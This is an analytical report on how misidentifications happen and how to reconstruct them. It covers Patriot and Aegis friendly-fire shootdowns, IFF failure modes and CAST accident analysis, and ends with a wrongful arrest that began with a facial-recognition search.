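The accounts also disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. A 2019 CNA report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In Hawley's account, nobody meant to fire at that moment. According to Central Command, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre ordered the battery to "launch status", two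 missiles launched, and staff had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This wording fits Hawley's account better. If Hawley is right, urging operators to think harder before approving a launch would not have been enough, because they needed a system that could be made ready without firing.

It is also unclear what the radar was following. CNA writes that the system misclassified the aircraft, which would suggest a problem with the labelling criteria. Hawley instead suspects the radar, writing that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference created a false track, after which the interceptor found the F/A-18 with its own seeker. Central Command did not explain the mistake, and without recordings outsiders probably cannot determine which account is right.

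The US investigators did not agree about blame either. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missiles after launch, but Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley considers the board's recommendation hindsight bias, which means judging a decision by what people learned afterwards.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf and damaged its radar. Nobody was hurt. A Central Command spokesman said the next day that the battery's radar had locked on to the jet, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

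Trench Art reports that the Air Force insisted the pilot did not know the radar belonged to a Patriot, and the Defense Science Board likewise says the pilot thought it was an enemy battery. Trench Art also quotes an F-16 pilot who complained that Patriots regularly locked on to friendly aircraft and was glad that one radar was out of action. The quote is evidence of how pilots felt about Patriots, but it doesn't show whether the pilot in this clash knew what the radar was.

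The pilot and the battery may have misidentified each other, but only the pilot fired. The public evidence does not show what label, if any, the battery had given the F-16. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the equipment on automatic, but cites no source. If that is true, nobody was at the console to correct a wrong label, so the claim would be the first thing to check in the classified investigation. *Machine Failing* still counts the incident against Patriot, which gives three friendly fire incidents in 12 engagements instead of two in 11.

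### Different inquiries, different causes

Central Command and the British government published their findings on the Tornado on the same day, 14 May 2004. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*. The British board listed eight contributory factors:

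- Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles
- the rules of engagement for those missiles
- Patriot firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's operation on its own
- Patriot IFF procedures
- the condition of ZG710's IFF
- aircraft routes and airspace control
- the orders and instructions given to aircrew

The US and British investigators had shared their evidence openly, so their accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Central Command named a fault in a British aircraft, while five of the eight factors the British identified concern Patriot and how the US Army used it. Each account is therefore mostly about the other country's mistakes. But the British also criticised themselves, and the head of Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended changes to the Tornado's cockpit warning.

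In 2005 the Defense Science Board reviewed all three incidents together and identified three shortfalls: Mode 4 had performed very poorly, air defence systems did not share their information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. It warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so these shortfalls are recurring weaknesses and not necessarily the causes of each incident. The Tornado case shows all three. In the F/A-18 case, poor information sharing and automatic firing are well documented, but Mode 4's role is not.

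The British board investigated one aircraft and found that its transponder had probably lost power. The Defense Science Board looked more widely and noted that Mode 4 had already performed badly in many training exercises and that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had reported a similar complaint from an Army briefing, that electronic identification had shown "low reliability". A battery that fires partly because it receives no reply is therefore relying on equipment that the Army had reason to distrust.

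### How long the crews had

Published times range from under ten seconds to three minutes, but they measure different things. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the British board. The Cove gives three minutes from the computer's classification to the destruction of the aircraft, which must include the missile's flight. NBC News reported that White had less than ten seconds to evade the missiles after he saw them launch, according to his father. CNA reports that the system launched automatically at the F/A-18 a few seconds after the order to change the launchers' mode.

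To judge whether a person could have prevented a shootdown, an assessor needs to know the time between the wrong label and the last moment when someone could have stopped the missile. Hawley notes that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, so there was somewhat more time to save the Tornado than the minute before launch. The extra seconds would have helped only if the battery had received new information, and it had no data link to receive it.

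### CAST and the levels above the crew

CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is a method for investigating accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based it on STAMP, her theory of why accidents happen. STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. People and machines at each level of a system are supposed to keep the level below within safe limits, using orders, rules and equipment, and they need reports back to know whether these are working. Many accidents occur because someone's picture of the situation is wrong, even if every part works as designed. A traditional investigation instead looks for a chain of failures, and often stops when it reaches a broken part or a person who made a mistake.

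McCarthy applied CAST to the Tornado. The method has nine steps:

1. Define the system and its hazards. In this case, a friendly aircraft flies within a battery's range, the battery does not recognise it, and the battery fires.
2. Write down the conditions that would prevent the accident, for example that there must be a way to terminate an engagement after launch.
3. Map who controls whom, and what information passes in each direction.
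4. Set out the events that led to the loss.
5. Examine the aircraft and the battery themselves, and ask why the equipment and procedures there did not prevent it.
6. Move up one level at a time and ask how each allowed the failure below it.
7. Look at communication and coordination across the whole structure.
8. Look for changes over time that had raised the risk.
9. Make recommendations.

Most of the work is in step 6. McCarthy's results, in brief, are as follows:

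| Level | What went wrong | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | Relied on Mode 4 alone to recognise a friend | A missile was attacking them |
| Tornado crew | Flew with a silent transponder | Their IFF was working |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | Let the battery operate without a data link or Mode 1 codes | Possibly that IFF would be enough |
| British air wing | Checked only Mode 4, and only on the ground | Someone would report a fault in flight |
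| Land command | Did not give batteries a full picture of the airspace | None identified |
| Air command | Set approach procedures that ignored the batteries | None identified |
| Combined headquarters in Qatar | Had incomplete policies on IFF checks, airspace and missile criteria | Ground checks were enough |

As the table shows, an investigation that looked for one cause would stop too early. People at four or five levels assumed that IFF would work, so a single fault defeated all of those levels at once. McCarthy also asks why no control point noticed during the mission that ZG710 was not answering, a question that the British summary leaves open. The battalion could have sent narrower missile criteria over the voice relay, and the crew could have typed them in by hand, so the missing data link does not fully explain why the battery still had the worldwide set.

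Step 8 led McCarthy to a decision that is easy to miss in a chain of events. Commanders knowingly let the battery operate without its communications equipment because troops nearby needed protection from missiles. That was a reasonable aim, but to judge whether the risk was acceptable, an assessor should ask what extra precautions commanders took to compensate, such as stricter firing rules. The board found no precautions that were strong enough.

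CAST identifies failures at every level but does not show which mattered most, so it works best when analysts also ask what each safeguard would have changed. McCarthy worked from published summaries and had to guess what some participants believed, including the battalion. The thesis places the battery near Camp Doha, a US base in Kuwait, whereas Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, describes it as guarding the air base where the Tornado was due to land. The Ministry of Defence's summary does not give the location. If Shukla is right, air planners were routing their own aircraft towards a battery at the destination, which would make their failure to allow for it harder to excuse.

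The assessor also has to decide how far up the structure to look. McCarthy stops at the headquarters in Qatar and leaves out Raytheon, which built Patriot, and the officials who bought it. *Machine Failing* argues that this gap is common because the military operators who usually staff boards of inquiry tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Its example is the 153-page official report on the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The report never mentioned RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. The study also argues that Raytheon put off getting feedback from Patriot's users until development was almost complete, when it was too late to change the basic design.

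Procurement cannot explain everything, since the battalion could have narrowed the criteria without changing the design. But extending the analysis would be particularly useful for the F/A-18, which McCarthy did not study. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs was also in a command post in Kuwait when a Raytheon employee burst in, shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the television crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. An inquiry that stopped at the tactical director's order would not explain why, weeks later, neither White nor the crew that fired on him had a reliable way to deal with a fault the Army had already seen.

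## Tracing failures of identification friend or foe

The Tornado lost in 2003 probably never answered the Patriot battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. But the battery's crew would have seen the same thing on their screen if the aircraft had answered and the reply had not reached them. When an inquiry reports that an aircraft did not respond, the assessor still needs to find out where the exchange failed.

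### How an exchange works

An IFF exchange has four steps:

1. An interrogator, a transmitter that usually works alongside a radar, sends out a pattern of pulses. The pattern specifies a mode, which is the type of reply required.
2. The aircraft's transponder recognises the pattern, waits a fixed time and transmits a coded reply.
3. The interrogator's equipment checks whether the code is acceptable.
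4. Software works out where the reply came from and links it to the radar track at that position. If the code is correct, the operator's screen then shows that track as a friend.

Linking a reply to a track depends on timing. A challenge takes 100 microseconds to reach an aircraft 30 kilometres away. The transponder waits 3 microseconds before replying, and the reply takes another 100 to return. The equipment subtracts the wait from the 203 microseconds, halves the rest and multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance. The direction comes from where the antenna was pointing.

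A reply in the older, unencrypted modes lasts about 20 microseconds. If two aircraft lie in nearly the same direction and their distances from the interrogator differ by less than about 3 kilometres, their replies overlap and the equipment may misread the codes.

| Mode | What the reply contains | Users | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A two-digit code, often for the type of mission | Military | No |
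| 2 | A four-digit code for a particular aircraft or unit | Military | No |
| 3 | A four-digit code, usually one that air traffic control has assigned | Military and civil | No |
| 4 | An answer that is correct only if both sides have the current secret key | US and allied forces | Yes |
| 5 | A more secure version of Mode 4, which can also carry the aircraft's position | US and allied forces | Yes |

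Only a valid reply in Mode 4 or 5, the encrypted modes, is strong evidence of a friend, because anyone with a suitable transponder can send an unencrypted code. Airliners cannot answer in either encrypted mode, so a warship that challenges one in Mode 4 will get no reply even if everything is working.

The exchange can fail in four main ways:

| Failure | What the crew sees | Evidence that can reveal it |
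|---|---|---|
| The aircraft sends no valid reply | No friendly symbol | Transponder checks, and logs from other units that challenged the same aircraft |
| The aircraft replies, but the reply never reaches the crew's screen | No friendly symbol | Another ship or aircraft that received the reply at the time |
| The software or an operator links a reply to the wrong track | A wrong code or symbol | Recordings that show where the reply came from and where the track was |
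| The crew treats silence as proof of an enemy | An unknown aircraft | Voice recordings and statements about what the crew believed |

### Mode 4 and the missing replies

The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises before the 2003 war, and was puzzled that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support" to be fixed properly. The Board's public summary gives no failure rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many friendly aircraft were failing to respond at any one time.

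The 2003 Army briefing that Government Executive reported on gives one reason a transponder may not reply. In earlier tests and exercises, so many units sent challenges that they overloaded the aircraft's transponders. The problem gets worse as more friendly forces arrive, because each ship, battery and fighter adds challenges. Checking one aircraft on the ground would not reveal it. Exercises in the region had also shown that too few aircraft were being positively identified, and the briefing attributed this to "too many points of failure".

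Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, said that joint tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems when air defence systems tried to tell friend from foe. In a 1995 report, he traced some of these problems to differences in the message formats and software that the services used to match up their tracks.

Both the Board and the Army briefing recommended backing up electronic identification with procedures, such as corridors reserved for friendly aircraft. A corridor can protect an aircraft without a working transponder, but only if the pilot stays inside the corridor and the missile crews know where it is.

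### Two Black Hawks and a one-second reply

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The F-15 pilots, who were enforcing a no-fly zone, had challenged the helicopters in Mode 1 and Mode 4.

Air Force investigators could explain the Mode 1 failure. The helicopters were transmitting the code for flights in Turkey, but the F-15s' equipment was checking for the code that aircraft were supposed to use inside the zone. Nobody had told the Army crews about the second code, so as far as they knew, their transponders were set correctly.

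The Mode 4 failure was harder to explain. The lead pilot saw a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing for the rest of the challenge, and the investigators could not establish why. Mountains may have blocked the signal, the two helicopters may have garbled each other's replies because they were flying together, or the equipment on one of the aircraft may have been faulty.

A US E-3 radar aircraft was also watching the area, and the Black Hawk crews had reported to it when they entered the zone. Its screens showed IFF replies from the helicopters shortly before the attack, but its controllers did not warn the F-15 pilots. The pilots flew past for a closer look and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraq's Soviet-built Hind helicopters. Without the E-3's evidence that the transponders were transmitting, the case would look much more like the Tornado's to an assessor.

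The one-second reply should have counted for more than the lack of a reply afterward, because an Iraqi helicopter had almost no way to produce a correct encrypted answer, even briefly, while a friendly one could easily lose contact.

### Iran Air 655 and a reply from somewhere else

The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner's transponder was sending a Mode 3 code, as an airliner should, and the ship received it. But a sailor also reported a Mode 2 code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

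Navy investigators found only Mode 3 replies from the airliner in the ship's recordings. They thought the Mode 2 code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had taken off from, which Iran's air force also used. To challenge a particular aircraft, the operator had to place a marker over it by hand, and the marker did not follow the aircraft. If the operator left the marker over the airport for about 90 seconds after take-off, a military aircraft there could have answered a challenge meant for the airliner.

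This failure is more dangerous than a missing reply, which leaves an aircraft unidentified, because the Mode 2 code gave the crew what looked like positive evidence of a fighter.

A similar error with track numbers may explain why crew members reported a descending aircraft when the recordings showed the airliner climbing. The ship's computer merged its own track of the airliner with one from another US ship, gave the airliner a new number, then reused the old number for a distant aircraft. Later analysts suggested that someone in the crew asked about the old number and got the distant aircraft's altitude, though this remains a hypothesis.

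### When silence counts as an answer

*Vincennes* also radioed warnings to the airliner and got no answer. The ship sent most of them on a military emergency frequency that airliners don't monitor, and the pilots may not have realised that the others were for them. The ship's crew still took the silence as another sign that the aircraft was hostile.

When a track does not answer a challenge, the odds that it is an enemy equal the odds before the challenge, multiplied by the probability that an enemy would not answer and divided by the probability that a friend would not answer.

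In Iraq in 2003 there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If missiles never answer an IFF query and friendly aircraft fail to answer 1 per cent of the time, silence multiplies the odds of an enemy by 100, but the odds are still 40 to 1 that the track is friendly. If friendly aircraft fail to answer half the time, silence only doubles the odds of an enemy. If the crew's own IFF equipment is broken, a friend is as likely to be silent as an enemy, so silence is no evidence of an enemy.

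A crew would seldom start from odds of 4,000 to 1. A fast track heading for the battery just after a missile warning is much more suspicious than an average flight. But that suspicion should come from the track's behaviour and the warning. A missing IFF reply adds little unless the crew knows that the system is working.

Kevin Eyer, a retired US Navy captain who commanded three cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that ships under air attack are expected to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". The rule exists because a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, but it also means that a fault in the IFF system can make every friendly aircraft nearby a possible target.

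### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea late on 21 December 2024 (GMT) and narrowly missed a second jet. *Gettysburg* used a much newer version of Aegis, the air defence system that *Vincennes* had carried. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the loss even more puzzling because the aircraft was on a predictable refuelling mission.

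The USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s group, which was fighting Yemen's Houthi movement. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.

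#### The faults

Sailors described several intermittent IFF faults. The screen showed old replies or failed to show Mode 5 replies. The IFF data did not match the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network through which ships and aircraft pool their radar data. Some tracks also moved in spirals. The ship could therefore lose a reply on the way to the screen or fail to link it to the right track.

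Intermittent faults are particularly hard for a crew to recognize. If the system correctly identifies several aircraft in a row, operators have good reason to trust it when the next one shows no reply.

Link 16, a radio network over which ships and aircraft automatically share their positions and identities, should have backed up the IFF, but its performance had been deteriorating for weeks. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, points to a fault in the part of the system that reports where friendly aircraft are, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The ship's two main electronic means of recognising friendly aircraft were therefore both unreliable.

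#### The evening

The sequence below comes mainly from the investigation as reported by Air Force Times, with times in Greenwich time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier's aircraft leave to strike Yemen, after a planning brief that did not reach every unit |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassign strike aircraft to air defence |
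| As the aircraft return | *Gettysburg* crew members believe all friendly aircraft have landed |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | *Gettysburg* fires one missile at each of two F/A-18s |
| For almost five minutes after the first report | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

Link 16 came back more than two hours before the launches, so that outage alone cannot explain them. The investigation found further losses of Link 16 in the hours before the shootdown, but the published accounts don't show what the ship was receiving from the two aircraft at 11:25.

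The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights, changed while the F/A-18s were flying back. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was faulty. They saw the returning aircraft as unknown contacts, although several other pieces of information should have identified them as friendly.

The radar picture was also poor. A helicopter was landing on *Gettysburg*, so the crew reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches. An E-2D radar aircraft watching the area had radar trouble.

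Each of these facts made the next one more misleading. Operators who believed that every friendly aircraft had landed would probably suspect an unknown one heading for the carrier. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the strike group had also shot down two cruise missiles and two drones. Those shootdowns made it easy to believe that another missile was coming. Investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. In the calculation above, the crew gave the missing reply the weight it would have had on a ship with working equipment.

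#### A reply that may have arrived earlier

Station HYPO published a more detailed, unofficial account of the misidentification before the Navy released its investigation. Eyer attributes the account to people who knew parts of the story.

In this account, one operator received a positive Mode 5 reply from the F/A-18. The crew then cut back the radar for the helicopter, and the system lost track of the aircraft. When the radar picked it up again, the ship treated it as a new object, without the earlier friendly identification, and mistook it for an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the aircraft from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the ship's computer system.

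The published findings support parts of Eyer's account, including the reduced radar coverage and the failures to display Mode 5 replies, but press reports of the findings do not mention the earlier positive reply. If Eyer is right, asking only whether the aircraft ever replied would be misleading. The assessor would need to know whether the identification was still attached to the track when the crew decided to fire.

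Eyer also explains that Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before a missile launch and blocks the ship from firing on an aircraft that gives a valid reply. This safeguard depends on the IFF equipment that was failing. If a friendly aircraft's reply does not get through, Aegis does not block the launch.

#### The two missiles

The crew of the first F/A-18 thought the missile was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them, and rescuers recovered both aviators. About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18, which had just taken fuel from the first, saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

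There were at least two wrong identifications that night, and probably three, but counting only lost aircraft would show one error. Central Command's first statement mentioned only the aircraft that was shot down, so the near miss was not officially made public until the Navy released the investigation a year later.

Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word of a possible friendly fire incident spread through the strike group. Investigators criticised the battle watch captain for not giving an order for nearly five minutes, and found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. But the two launches came within about a minute of each other, so an admiral on another ship had very little time to understand the first mistake and prevent the second. The captain's delay mattered more for any other aircraft still in the air.

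#### Equipment or people?

Investigators held *Gettysburg*'s captain responsible. They concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to intervene, but did not use "forceful backup", the Navy's term for pressing a warning until the person in command acts on it.

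The equipment still mattered a great deal. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships, not only cruisers, and the Navy has since paid for repairs. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting, and the public accounts describe no other case of one shooting down an American aircraft, which suggests the software fault was not enough by itself to cause a shootdown. On *Gettysburg* it coincided with an unfamiliar strike group, a change of shift and a mistaken belief about who had landed.

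The available documents weigh these causes differently. The press release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and poor cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. An assessor who relied on it alone would record a human error and miss the technical failure, while someone who read only about the software would miss that sailors could have stopped the launch. The full report is also incomplete because parts of it are redacted.

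Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, accepted some of the blame for not assessing the combined risk from faulty equipment and an unpractised strike group. The Tornado case raised a similar question about the commanders who let the Patriot battery operate without its communications equipment.

### Two cases from 2026

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 during fighting with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the aircraft by mistake and that the cause was under investigation.

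Many people took "air defences" to mean missile batteries on the ground. A day later, the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Rogoway (2026), writing for the defence news site TWZ, could not confirm this but found it plausible. Video showed one F-15E spinning down with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, which is more typical of a small air-to-air missile than of a large one fired from the ground. The survival of all six people also suggests a small air-to-air missile.

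Air & Space Forces Magazine also heard from its own sources that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible (Ryan, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*). The two reports may draw on the same early assessment, so they may not be independent. Central Command declined to comment further. The fighter explanation is therefore likely but unofficial. It doesn't contradict the original statement, since a fighter can be part of a country's air defences.

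None of these accounts establishes whether IFF failed. To decide that, an assessor would need to know whether the Kuwaiti pilot challenged the F-15Es, whether the two air forces had compatible codes that day, and whether other units were receiving the Americans' replies. If the pilot never sent a challenge, the equipment could have been working correctly.

There is even less evidence on the other case. A US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected and was rescued. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Central Command gave its first public explanation two days later, when it attributed the crash in a preliminary assessment to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) adds that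 the incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and US forces, and that a full investigation was still under way.

"Incorrect targeting" could mean that the other pilot mistook the F-16 for an enemy, that a sensor locked on to the wrong aircraft, or that a missile meant for a drone homed in on the F-16 instead. Only the first would be the kind of identity mistake that IFF exists to prevent. Slayton adds that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before the pilot ejected.

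## Reconstructing a wrongful arrest that began with a face search

Reconstructing a wrongful arrest takes the same method as reconstructing a military's shootdown of its own aircraft, but the sources differ. Armed forces normally hold an inquiry after a shootdown, while an outsider studying a wrongful arrest usually has to work from a lawsuit and any police records it quotes.

The most detailed public case is that of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested him on a charge of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors dropped the charge in October. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on his behalf on 10 June 2026 and revised the suit in July.

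The claims in the revised version, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), vary widely in strength. Some passages quote police notes or the warrant application, wording the police would find hard to deny. Others rest on Dillon's memory. Many begin with "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the lawyers think something is true but cannot yet prove it. All of it is one side's allegation, and it contains at least one error. It puts 69 days between the arrest and the end of the case, but its own dates are 59 days apart. Press accounts contain errors too. CBS News calls Dillon "Richard" and dates the arrest to 2023.

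### The image

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man twice asked a girl under 12 to leave the restaurant with him. The next morning an officer watched the security video and attached two cellphone photographs to his report. Dillon's lawyers believe these were pictures of the computer screen, and that the lead investigator sent them to other police agencies instead of the video. The lawyers describe the man's face as partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing a screen would have added glare and lost more detail.

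An investigator should obtain the original video, the exact file that was searched and a record of any editing. Counting the pixels between the eyes in the searched file is a quick check on image quality. US forensic guidance, quoted by the ACLU, recommends 64 to 128 pixels and accepts the lower end only in ideal conditions. The National Physical Laboratory's test photographs had about 200. Dillon's lawyers believe the image was below standard but give no pixel count.

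Better evidence may have been available. The restaurant's manager told the investigator that the man was a regular customer, so older video might have shown him more clearly. He also collected food without ordering at the counter, which suggests he ordered by phone and left an account or payment record. Dillon's lawyers believe the police never asked for the older video or the records. A reconstruction could check how long the restaurant kept them, because the police cannot be blamed for missing evidence that no longer existed.

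### The search and the person who chose the name

On 15 December 2023, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate and larger force, answered the request for help. The investigator wrote in their notes that the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

A search normally returns a list, so somebody had to decide to pass on this name. Dillon's lawyers believe that the sergeant did not send the other candidates, their scores or a warning that the result was only a lead, and that no second examiner checked it. An investigator should ask for:

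- the search log, with the name and version of the algorithm, the gallery and the threshold
- the full candidate list, with every rank and score
- the number of searches the operator ran, because trying several images and reporting the best score gives lookalikes more chances
- the message that went to the requesting officer

It is not even clear which system the search used. When the suit began, the ACLU of Florida said the search used the statewide system run by the Pinellas County sheriff. That system held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs. The July complaint refers only to a face recognition database, and the Pinellas sheriff is no longer a defendant.

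The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had faced a dispute over this step before. In 2015, one of its analysts sent detectives Willie Allen Lynch's photograph and criminal history after a search that produced a low score. The analyst later testified that they did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives conceded that they never received the other candidates' photographs. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but a jury convicted him, so the case is a documented failure of procedure in which the misidentification remains disputed.

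### Why a 93 per cent match is not a 93 per cent chance

Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reported that the software had 93 per cent confidence that the suspect was Dillon, treating a similarity score as a probability of identity. The sheriff's office has encouraged this easy mistake. In Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026), it called the score "a probability rating" of how alike the patterns in two photographs are. The score is only a position on the developer's scale. To turn it into a probability of identity, an investigator needs to know how often two different people score that high and how many people are in the gallery.

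Suppose that the gallery holds 38.5 million different people, that the chance of the culprit being among them is 50 per cent, and that the culprit, if present, has an 80 per cent chance of scoring 93 or more. The average search then returns 0.4 culprits at that level. The number of innocent people depends on the algorithm:

| Pairs of different people who score 93 or more | Innocent people returned per search | Share of returned people who are the culprit |
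|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.85 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.385 | 51% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0385 | 91% |

The score is 93 in every row. With a poor photograph, the culprit's 80 per cent chance might fall to 20, which would lower the 51 per cent in the third row to 21. Nobody can tell which row applies to Dillon without the name of the algorithm and its test results on similar images.

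### The lineup

On 10 January 2024 an officer other than the lead investigator showed the restaurant manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". More than two months had passed since the incident. She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said, although she believed she knew him from earlier visits. According to the complaint, nobody showed the girl any photographs.

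Even if Dillon was innocent, a witness with a good memory of the culprit's face might well pick him from this lineup. The police normally choose the other five people, called fillers, because they resemble the suspect, but the software had chosen Dillon because he resembled the man in the video. He was therefore likely to look more like the culprit than any filler did.

An invented example illustrates the effect. Suppose the candidate from the search has a 20 per cent chance of being the culprit, or odds of 1 to 4. A witness picks the real culprit from a lineup 60 per cent of the time. If detectives had found an innocent suspect in a way unrelated to appearance, such as a tip, the witness might pick that person 5 per cent of the time. If a face search found the innocent suspect, the witness might do so 45 per cent of the time.

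| How the detective reasons | Chance before the lineup | How much a pick multiplies the odds | Chance after the lineup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect came from a tip | 20% | 12 (60 ÷ 5) | 75% |
| Suspect came from a face search | 20% | 1.33 (60 ÷ 45) | 25% |
| Treats the score as a probability and the lineup as independent | 93% | 12 | 99.4% |

The last row combines both errors. A detective who reasons this way would be almost certain about a man who is probably innocent.

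Dillon's lawyers argue that the manager's choice merely repeated the search result. That is slightly too strong, because a witness may remember things that the camera did not record well, such as a scar. How much the choice adds depends on how closely the innocent person resembles the culprit. An investigator can test this by showing volunteers the still from the restaurant video, then the six photographs, and asking which person they saw. If most of them pick Dillon, the manager's choice adds little to the search result.

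The test requires the six photographs in their original order. The investigator should also obtain the instructions to the witness, any recording, the name of whoever chose the fillers, and any description witnesses gave before the search. They should find out whether the officer showing the photographs knew which one was the suspect, because an officer who knows can give hints unintentionally.

### The evidence that pointed away from Dillon

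The day before the lineup, the lead investigator asked for number plate records for Dillon's two vehicles from 1 to 3 November. An analyst found that no plate reader in the county had recorded either vehicle. Dillon also lived more than 300 miles from a restaurant where the culprit was supposedly a regular.

These facts can go into the same calculation, again with invented figures. If 1 per cent of the restaurant's regulars live that far away, compared with 30 per cent of innocent lookalikes in a Florida gallery, the chance that Dillon is the culprit drops from 25 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the readers would also have caught the culprit's car 60 per cent of the time, the chance drops to about 0.4 per cent.

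The plate records are fairly weak evidence, since the culprit could have come in another car. The distance is much stronger evidence, but that depends on whether the manager was right that the man was a regular. Her claim is a problem for the police case either way. If he was a regular, he was very unlikely to be Dillon, and if he wasn't, she had less reason to be sure of his face.

Dillon says the investigator also phoned him on the day of the search result. He says he denied ever having been to Jacksonville Beach, offered to cooperate and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the investigator never recorded the call. Phone company records could confirm that it took place. Dillon also says he reported the call to two police departments and both told him it sounded like a hoax, so their call logs are worth requesting.

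### The warrant and the arrest

The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when the investigator applied for a warrant. A judge signed it the next day. The application repeated the "93% match" sentence and stated that the manager had picked the same man face recognition had identified. According to the complaint, the application left out the plate search, the phone call, the manager's remark about a regular customer, the distance to Dillon's home and the poor quality of the image.

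An investigator can check most of this by comparing the warrant application with everything in the file on the day the judge signed it. This comparison is unusually reliable because it uses the police's own documents rather than anyone's memory. Omissions from the application can also decide a lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit over a cheque fraud arrest. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to think that the detective would not have obtained a warrant with a full account. The detective denies wrongdoing.

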